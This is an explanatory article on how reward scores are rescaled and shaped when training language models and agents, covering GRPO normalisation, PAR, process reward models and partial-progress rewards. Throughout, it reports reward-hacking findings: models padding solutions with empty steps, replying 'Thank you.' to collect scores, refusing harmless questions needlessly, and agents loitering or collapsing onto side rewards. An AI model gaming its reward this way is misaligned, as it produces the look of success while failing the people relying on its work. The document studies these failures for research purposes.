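*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses progress estimates to train language models that act in text-based games. For each task, a model reads the instructions and one successful run, then writes a list of milestones with values between 0 and 1. In a task that involves taking a cup to a sink, finding the cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. During training, the same model judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value is the potential.

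The researchers tested seven models on ALFWorld, a game about household chores, and ScienceWorld, a game about school science. On average, the models correctly judged which of two situations showed more progress 92.5% of the time. For ALFWorld, the test left out pairs with nearly equal progress, which made it easier. Choosing the correct milestone was harder, and the models did so 74.7% of the time on average. The model the researchers later used for training chose correctly 86.7% of the time in ALFWorld and 70.0% in ScienceWorld.

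They then trained three language models in both games and compared their method with GRPO, a standard method that compares several attempts at the same task. This version of GRPO used only the attempts' final outcomes. The milestones raised the success rate, averaged over three runs, in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gain was in ScienceWorld, from 66.4% to 74.7%.

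Unlike the other two language-model projects, this one doesn't claim to preserve the best policy. The reward has the usual form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99, but the program discounts later rewards by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 per step, so the potentials no longer cancel. The remaining terms favour runs that make progress early and keep it, as the researchers intended.

In principle, this brings back a reason to avoid risks. An agent that stands still forever at 0.9 loses about 0.15 instead of the full 0.9. But success earns a reward of 10, far more than the potential can provide. If the last move either completes the task or loses all progress for good, the agent should still try it whenever its chance of success is above about 7%.

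The size of the success reward offers less protection when every attempt fails. The program divides differences in return by their typical size within a group of eight attempts at the same task. If all eight fail, the differences come only from the milestones, and dividing by a small number magnifies them. This lets the agent learn from tasks it can't yet solve, but it also increases the influence of errors in the milestone judgements on those tasks.

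The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the potential. The new method also gives each action its own credit, while the GRPO version gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Its milestones also contain information from a successful run that the GRPO agents never received. Zhao and colleagues didn't report a version with the ordinary discount of 0.99, in which the intermediate potentials would cancel. That version would show whether giving up policy invariance improved the results.

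## How are reward scores rescaled when language models are trained?

Developers rescale reward scores mainly by passing each score through a curve that flattens out at high values, or by multiplying all the scores for a prompt by the same factor. Either change affects how far training moves the model from its starting point. Flattening high scores can delay reward hacking, but neither method reverses the order when the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one.

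In language model training, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole answer y. The model usually receives one score for the finished answer, although agents that work in many steps may receive rewards along the way. When the only reward comes at the end, the model can't collect more by cycling or loitering, but it can still learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly.

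### Training against a reward model

In the standard kind of reward model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the network's scores r predict people's choices between two answers through the sigmoid σ:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the network predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2 points, its predicted chance is 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so they would stay the same if the network added 3 to its scores for every answer to one prompt. Scores for different prompts therefore aren't comparable.

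The language model then trains to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the starting model. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the model's own answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

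π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, a lead of one point multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by 2.7. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 7.4.

### How a higher score can mean worse answers

In *over-optimisation*, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how this can happen with a reward model that is right about all the common answers. The starting model gives answers A and B 49% of the time each, and answer C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores each answer at 0.6 times its quality, but adds 0.4 to C for a feature that it wrongly favours. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the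 formula for the best policy gives these results:

| Penalty β | Share of answer C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Weakening the penalty at first shifts probability from B to A, which improves the answers. As the penalty weakens further, C becomes the most likely answer. The starting model rarely wrote C, so people comparing its answers would rarely have had a chance to correct the mistake.

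*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern using a "gold" reward model in place of the human judges, and found formulas that predict the gold score from the KL divergence. Larger language models gained less from training but over-optimised about as much as smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore had no clear advantage in that experiment over stopping training earlier.

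A model may get worse before it has drifted far. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with an automatic proxy reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence, which measures this drift, was still only about 0.007. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a set of 320 questions, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

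A wrong score doesn't always have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so selecting for a higher proxy score can't make the answers worse. Errors are harmful when they favour answers the model can learn to produce more often.

### A factor for each prompt

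Suppose a developer multiplies all scores for prompt x by a positive factor w(x). For that prompt, the objective becomes

w(x) · average of r − β · KL = w(x) · [average of r − (β/w(x)) · KL]

The factor in front of the brackets doesn't change which policy is best. Doubling the scores for a prompt is therefore the same as halving its penalty, and the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(w(x) · r(x, y)/β)

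Suppose β = 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one of which scores one point higher than the other. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. Multiplying the reward by w = 2 raises this share to 98%, and multiplying it by w = 0.5 lowers it to 73%.

Multiplying a prompt's scores by a factor doesn't change which answer scores higher. A language model that answers a single prompt also can't steer toward states with a larger factor, as an agent in a task with many steps can. But all the prompts train the same network, so if improving the answers to one prompt makes the answers to another worse, the prompt with the larger factor has more influence on the result.

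Applying a curve to the scores has a similar effect within a prompt. Where the curve has a slope of 0.1, a small difference in score counts for a tenth as much, as if the penalty were ten times as strong. A curve that flattens at high scores therefore tightens the penalty among answers that already score well. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that any increasing curve is enough to pick the best of several answers. The shape of the curve matters in training because each gain in score is balanced against the drift needed to get it. Other methods reduce the scaling factor where the reward model's scores are uncertain.

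### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a curve from a definition of success. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. If r_ref(x) is the reference answer's score, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref(x)), and the model trains on its logarithm:

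u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The exponential in the formula for the best policy then cancels the logarithm. With β = 1, each answer's probability is its starting probability times its chance of being good, rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1.

Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%. The second answer's raw score is 2.3 points higher, which multiplies its odds against the first by 10. The transformed score multiplies those odds by only about 1.01 (0.999/0.99). People would hardly notice the difference between these answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

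The reference has to vary with the prompt because raw scores have no common zero point. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues aimed to set it at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used stock replies such as "I can't answer that". They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on conversations between people and an assistant, then compared models at similar KL divergences. Models trained with the transformed scores did better at every divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2. They also relied less on two habits that the reward models scored highly, writing lists and telling people to consult a professional. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the one used in training, so the two may share some mistakes, but PaLM 2 provides a more independent check.

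Neither part of the transformation improved results alone. Subtracting the reference changed nothing, as expected, because a constant for each prompt cancels out in the formula for the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt made results worse.

The method also changes how scores for two goals combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the balanced answer ranks higher, with 0.81 against 0.45. In the experiments, this sum gave better results than any weighted sum of raw scores that the researchers tried.

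### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, *Preference As Reward* (PAR), has the starting model write M reference answers to each prompt, and the reward is the average of

σ(r(x, y) − r_ref)

over those references. This is the reward model's own estimate of how often people would prefer the new answer to an old one. The methods reward a two-point gain in score very differently, depending on where it starts:

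| Score relative to the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Both curves flatten at high rewards. Far below the reference, an increase in the original reward raises the log-sigmoid reward by almost the same amount but raises the PAR reward only slightly, so the log-sigmoid puts more weight on fixing very bad answers. PAR is steepest at the reference, where most answers score at the start of training because the same model wrote the reference answers.

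One of the two reasons Fu and colleagues give for this shape is that high scores are less trustworthy, so the reward should level off there. They found that the reward model's predicted preference tracked a stronger model's judgements up to about 0.8, then became unreliable. A response reaches 0.8 when it scores only 1.4 points above the reference. At that point PAR's slope is still 64% of its maximum, so the reward keeps rising through much of the unreliable range.

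The other reason is that PPO, the training algorithm they used, trains a second network called a critic to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. They prove that PAR limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.999, as in their experiments, this limit is a million, which is too loose to be much use in practice. A simpler and stronger argument is that a single reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, and the KL penalties add little to that if β is small.

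### How Preference As Reward performed

Fu and colleagues first tested PAR on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They compared it with raw scores and seven other methods. Four rescale the scores by standardising them with a running mean and standard deviation, clipping them to within one standard deviation of the mean, mapping them linearly to between 0 and 1 (min-max), or applying a log-sigmoid function. The other three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models, ODIN separates length from quality, and Reg adds a regularisation term to the reward model's training.

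The table shows how often another model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusted for answer length. The starting model scores 50% by definition.

| Method | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Min-max | 67.0% |
| WARM | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Raw scores | 0.1% |
| Standardising, clipping, ODIN, Reg | 0 to 0.03% |

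Training on raw scores severely degraded the model's replies. A user who asked for an introductory slide on chip design in aerospace got a reply about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "captivating cosmic threads". Another, who asked to compare the prices of two holidays, got a long advertisement for the Caribbean with no prices.

The strong result for min-max suggests that much of the benefit came from making the rewards smaller. If scores have ranged over 20 points so far, min-max divides them by 20, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 20. The experiments used a very weak penalty of β = 0.005, and Fu and colleagues found in a separate test that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The benchmark table lacks the natural comparison, a raw-score model with a stronger penalty. The same problem may explain why the log-sigmoid did poorly here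 but well in the earlier tests, where Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried many penalty strengths.

The curve does seem to help. During a second pass of training, the win rates of min-max and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high. Min-max and PAR both keep rewards between 0 and 1, so the size of the rewards alone can't explain the difference. PAR also worked about as well with one reference answer as with ten, and much better than a sigmoid without a reference.

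Even with a flattened curve, the model still has an incentive to chase very high scores. With β = 0.005, going from 4 to 6 points above the reference adds only 0.016 to the reward, but that multiplies an answer's odds by about 22 under the best policy. Training may take a long time to reach that policy, because small differences in reward give the model little to learn from. PAR's results over two passes therefore don't show that it would resist reward hacking indefinitely. Fu and colleagues report that it hardly improves the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

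Later tests used four models and a dataset of conversations about helpfulness. With PPO and raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B's also collapsed, but both models stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did about equally well with raw scores and with PAR. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, judged these tests, and two of the researchers checked 200 of its comparisons. They put PAR's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, although each agreed with the judge on only about three-quarters of the individual comparisons.

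PAR helped less with GRPO, which needs no critic. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly higher with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). A method that trains directly on people's choices, without a reward model, reached about 0.74 with the Llama model. A developer with a good set of human comparisons may therefore not need to rescale rewards.

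### Dividing by the spread of a group's rewards

GRPO includes a rescaling of its own. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, and training uses each answer's *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The model becomes more likely to write answers with positive advantages and less likely to write the others. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt a factor w(x) that depends on how much its rewards vary. This division also cancels any other factor a developer applies to the prompt's rewards, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the standard deviation by 10.

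This may partly explain why PAR helped less with GRPO. Suppose half the answers to a prompt score 4 points above the reference and half score 6. PAR shrinks the difference from 2 to 0.016, but after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as with raw scores. PAR can still change the advantages in groups with a wider mix of scores. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic, and the two explanations could both be true.

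For maths and programming problems, an automatic checker often gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) and the factor is

w = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

The scaling factor is 2 when the model's success rate on a problem is 50% and about 4.6 when the rate is 5% or 95%, so the factor changes as the model learns. A problem that starts at 5% loses its extra weight as its success rate approaches 50%, then regains it as the rate rises further.

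Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what happens in a group of limited size. With eight answers, the factor and the size of the resulting update are:

| Right answers out of 8 | Factor | Update with division | Update without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
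| 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The model still learns most from evenly split groups, but the division narrows the gap. A group with one right answer has 66% of the effect of an even split, compared with 44% without the division. The factor also can't exceed 3.0 here, since the model learns nothing from groups that are all right or all wrong. At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups contain no right answer. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found a similarly narrow range in training runs with groups of eight, with average factors of 2.84 for the hardest problems and 2.43 for easy ones.

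In the limit of very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a problem, instead of the average of p itself. Both averages are highest when the model solves every problem, but they can favour different improvements along the way. Raising a hard problem from 5% to 15% adds 0.34 to the arcsine measure, while raising a medium one from 50% to 65% adds only 0.30. If only one of these were possible, GRPO would favour the first, even though the second adds more to the average success rate.

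### Is the division a mistake?

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a bias. They identify a second bias, which arises because GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 words gets half the penalty per word of one with 500, so the model has less reason to keep its wrong answers short. They propose removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation, and call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". In their experiments, wrong answers stopped growing longer during training while reasoning performance held up. Because they removed both divisions together, these results don't show the effect of removing the standard deviation alone.

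They also drop the KL penalty, because an automatic checker doesn't become less accurate as the model drifts. Without the penalty, a prompt's factor only sets how strongly that prompt influences updates to the shared network, and no longer affects the balance between score and drift.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way to choose a suitable step size. When a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a problem, its success rate changes slowly and smoothly as training adjusts the network, so a larger step is safe. They prove that the division speeds up learning under simplified conditions, such as when problems don't interfere with one another, but in their experiments interference grew during training.

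Midway through training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 3 percentage points higher with the division than without it on easier school maths problems, and about 7 points higher on harder ones, but the gap then narrowed. The division made no measurable difference for a model with 7 billion parameters that could already solve most of its training problems. Bay and Yearick found a larger effect in a simulation that used a single number to represent the model's skill at each of 6,000 problems. The success rate on the hardest quarter reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. In a real language model, however, learning one problem would also affect skill at others.

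Other comparisons favour Dr. GRPO slightly. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found accuracy gains of 0.003 and 0.018 with a model of 1 billion parameters, no more than the variation between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained a model to express its uncertainty accurately, and removing the division raised its results by 0.06 on average. For right-or-wrong rewards, the choice seems to matter less than the debate suggests, and the better choice depends on how many unsolved problems remain.

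The division is riskier with scores from a reward model because it magnifies tiny differences, as it does with milestone scores. If eight answers score between 5.00 and 5.02, their advantages are as large as if the scores had ranged from 0 to 20. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this amplifies the noise in the updates for prompts whose rewards vary little.

### What rescaling can't repair

Rescaling rewards with an increasing curve or a positive factor keeps answers in the same order, so it can't correct a reward that prefers the wrong one. For example, in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless, risky and ambiguous questions about images. The model should refuse risky questions, while the reference solutions for ambiguous ones give an answer with a short safety note. But the first reward, R1, gives 2.0 for refusing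 an ambiguous question and only 0.5 for answering it.

Applying any increasing function to the rewards would still give refusal the higher score. Multiplying the rewards by a smaller factor would only weaken the incentive to refuse. With β = 0.5, refusal's lead of 1.5 points multiplies the odds of refusing by 20. Dividing the rewards by 4 reduces that multiplier to about 2, so the model would still refuse more often than before training.

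R1 has a similar flaw on harmless questions. It correctly scores answering above refusing, but the score doesn't depend on what the answer contains, and it drops by 0.01 per word. So a six-word reply with no useful content scores 1.54, while a careful 150-word answer scores 0.10.

A second reward, R2, gives 0.5 for answering an ambiguous question and −0.2 for refusing, and adds a bonus for words that also appear in the reference solution. A much larger model judged how often the trained models' answers amounted to reward hacking, for example by refusing needlessly or replying with something generic. These are the results for training and testing without ambiguous questions:

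| Model size (parameters) | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

When ambiguous questions were included, the smallest model's rates rose to 48.1% and 30.6%. Larger models hacked less, but the largest model trained on R1 still gave a worse answer than its starting version in 54.9% of cases, compared with 26.4% for R2. All the models came from one family, and the judge may have made mistakes.

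Extra information in the reward helped only if the model couldn't fake it. A third version, R3, added credit for naming objects in the image, which a model can earn by listing objects without using them to answer the question. The hacking rate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher with R3 than with R2. Each difference amounts to only 7 to 11 of the 320 test answers, but the rate was higher at all four sizes.

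Yao and colleagues also compared training methods on a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for most other replies. GRPO led to hacking in 48% to 53% of answers, and RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, in 67% to 68%. The division reduces the advantage of an answer with a rare, very high reward. If one answer in a group of eight earns 5 and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO. But the division can't be the whole explanation, because a third method, DAPO, normally keeps it and had a hacking rate of 67.2% with the smallest model.

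## Should language model agents be paid for partial progress?

Rewarding a language model agent for partial progress makes sense when a task is so long that nearly every attempt fails, because a pass-or-fail reward gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. The reward should depend on how much of the task is done, not on how many steps the agent takes. Ordinary potential-based shaping often has no effect here, because it cancels out when training compares whole attempts. Some designers therefore deliberately change the task reward and accept the risk that the agent will learn to half-finish tasks reliably rather than complete them occasionally.

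### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when every attempt in a group fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, a project to train agents on long computer tasks, calculate that with eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups provide nothing to learn from. Larger groups only partly solve this. At a success rate of 5%, going from eight attempts to 16 lowers the share of such groups from 66% to 44%.

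Many training programs discard these groups and draw new ones. On long tasks, this discards most of the attempts made early in training, when the agent most needs a learning signal. A group with a single success is only slightly more useful, because all the failed attempts get the same negative advantage, whether they went wrong at the start or just before the end.

### Three ways to stop paying for length

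Solutions to maths problems consist of steps, so a designer can give partial credit by scoring each one. A *process reward model* is a network trained to predict whether a step is correct, often with a score between 0 and 1. Adding up the scores rewards length. A solution with ten steps at 0.6 earns 6, while a better one with four steps at 0.9 earns 3.6.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model trained on such sums learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. It then added steps containing a single meaningless word, and received a return of 146. In the researchers' main settings, a right answer earned 5, so six empty steps at 0.9 each would earn more than a right answer.

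Averaging the scores would put the two example solutions in the right order, but a solution could still raise its average by adding empty steps. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 averages 0.75, and adding eight empty steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.85. Gao and colleagues found that both averaging and a penalty for each step could still favour padded solutions, and they propose two other remedies.

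*Clipping* subtracts a threshold η from each score and lowers any positive result to zero:

reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0)

With the threshold η set to 0.8, each step scored 0.6 lowers the reward by 0.2, and each step scored 0.9 leaves it unchanged. Padding can't raise the reward, but the threshold has to suit the scores, because with η = 0.5 both example solutions would get zero.

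*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a right answer. The four steps at 0.9 therefore get 0, 0, 0.9 and 0. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is the score of the first step, however long the solution is.

Delta still leaves an incentive to pad answers with empty steps, because PPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose the model can either answer now or first write an empty step that scores 0.9. The extra step earns 0.9 and lowers the previous step's reward by 0.9, so the total stays the same. But the model has already written the previous step, so adding the empty step increases the rewards from this point on. Clipping the scores before taking the differences removes this incentive,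 because the rewards from any step onwards can then add up to at most zero.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose a third remedy, which values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst score, and later steps get none. In practice they use a smooth approximation, which replaces each score r with

r · exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

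and adds up the results. They set T = 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. For the solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the total is about 0.30.

The table compares the total reward from step scores under each rule, with η = 0.8 for clipping.

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.6 | Four steps at 0.9 | Effect of adding a fifth step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 3.6 | +0.9 |
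| Clipping | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Clipping, then Delta | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

### How the remedies worked in training

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved 24.9% of them before training and 30.6% after training on right answers alone. Adding the raw step scores lowered its score to 11.2% after one pass through the data. With both clipping and Delta, the model solved 31.4%.

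The remedies prevented the damage, but the step scores then added little. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, they changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The gains were larger, from 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely word.

Cheng and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between summing scores and taking the minimum. With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after 25 training steps. It learned to write thinking steps, which scored well, and to avoid attempting a solution, where it might make mistakes. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training on right answers in about 30% as many training steps.

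However, taking the minimum only delayed reward hacking. After about 270 steps, the model trained on step scores alone began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scored each step without access to what came after it, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Scoring a reply by its worst step can't prevent this, because a reply that consists of one harmless step has no bad step.

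Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems, about 800, kept training stable. Combining these checks with step scores gave an average of 53.3% over five maths benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for right answers alone. Nearly all of this advantage came from AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The combination also had the highest average with two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably does help, though by less than the 4-point lead over all five benchmarks.

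Later surveys have adopted both diagnoses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists clipping and Delta as protection against repetition and padding. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes summed step scores as a primary cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Both surveys summarise the original experiments, so they don't add independent evidence that the remedies work.

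### Why potential-based shaping can cancel out

Potential-based shaping rewards progress without changing the best policy, but that property can make it useless for comparing attempts. Nearly all language model training uses γ = 1, as Yang and colleagues note. With a potential of zero at the end, shaping then adds a total of −Φ(s₀) to the reward for each attempt. All attempts in a group share the starting state s₀, so this adds the same amount to each and doesn't change how they compare.

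Suppose four attempts at a problem start at zero progress, reach 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and then fail. Each one gains reward as it advances and loses all of it when it ends. All four totals are zero, so the attempt that reached 0.9 gets no more credit than the one that reached 0.1. A different starting potential wouldn't help, because it would add the same number to all four totals, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that such a shift leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

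Shaping can have an effect if training credits each step separately. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives an example with two actions, where the potential rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so the shaping rewards are 1 and −1. If both actions receive their total, 0, neither becomes more or less likely. If each receives its own reward, the first becomes more likely and the second less likely. These changes don't guarantee that the agent gets better at the task.

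The effect of shaping also depends on how many of the later rewards count toward an action's credit. Gupta and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the average update unchanged if an action is credited with all the rewards that follow it. An action gets extra credit for making progress only if training counts mainly the rewards that come soon after it. The agent is then no longer learning from the full return, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

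*World Potential Model* kept its milestone rewards from cancelling out by discounting later rewards more strongly than the potential did. Leaving the final potential in place is more direct.

### Rewarding unfinished work on purpose

Hu and colleagues chose to leave it in place. They built 1,170 training environments in seven fields, including software engineering, security and quantum computing. In one, the agent receives six months of messy retail records and has to build a clean database. For each environment, a program first generates the complete correct data, then turns it into files and damages them according to a recorded plan. The program therefore has the right answer, including the correct state after each stage of the work, and can measure progress without a trained reward model.

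The measure is a weighted list of checkable states, such as "the tables have the right columns" or "the sales totals are correct". The weights add up to 1. Each item gets a score between 0 and 1, but an item can't receive more credit than the lowest score among the items it depends on. Suppose three items have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, each depends on the one before, and their scores are 1, 0.5 and 1. The last item gets credit of only 0.5, and the progress is

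0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

The agent therefore earns little or no reward for correct totals calculated from a wrong table. If it overwrites a correct table with a faulty one, its progress falls and it loses reward.

The total reward for an attempt is

R = (1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ(final state)

A successful attempt earns 1.25, and a failed one earns at most 0.25. An agent that finishes the work but runs out of space before submitting it gets 0.25. Setting the final potential to zero would restore policy invariance, but it would also give all failed attempts the same reward again, so Hu and colleagues gave up invariance.

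They tested the measure on 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the retail task. None of the 192 attempts passed, so the agent would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. The progress scores, however, differed within every group.

### What the agents learned

Hu and colleagues used this reward to train a 27-billion-parameter model and tested it on 18 computing and maths tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 17% to 28% (only from three tasks to five), matching GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Its success rate on single attempts rose from 12% to 16%, while the two larger models reached 28%. Its single-attempt rate also rose from 4% to 10% on a subset of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and from 76.4% to 79.4% on the easier Terminal-Bench 2.1.

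These gains combine the effects of the new environments and the new reward. A smaller experiment separates them, using a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Average score | Solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Pass or fail, plus level of progress on every turn | 0.29 | 6% |
| Pass or fail, plus change in progress | 0.29 | 11% |

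The pass-or-fail reward achieved nothing here, which supports the case for partial credit. Each training step also took 16.7 hours of processor time with the pass-or-fail reward, compared with 9.0 hours when the reward was the change in progress. But the difference between 6% and 11% is a single task, and the comparison seems to use one training run per reward.

Rewarding the level of progress had the familiar side effect of making attempts longer, and more of them ran out of space before submitting anything. The agents may have been loitering to collect more reward.

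### What the agent may prefer to success

Hu and colleagues' reward always ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, but it can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and otherwise completes 90% of the work. Another passes 25% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. Their expected rewards are

0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33

0.25 × 1.25 ≈ 0.31

so training would favour the policy that passes less often. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. On tasks where the best models pass a quarter of the time, that leaves plenty of room for a wrong choice.

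The same problem can make an agent too cautious. If its progress is 0.9 and its last action will either finish the job or ruin it, the agent should act only if the chance of success is above 18%, whereas with a pass-or-fail reward it should always try.

Making the progress reward small may not make it safe. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game, with a reward of 10 for success. The agents also had to predict what they would observe next, and earned 0.1 times the change in their prediction score. These extra rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success. Yet every agent that kept receiving them under standard GRPO collapsed, ending up with nearly perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks.

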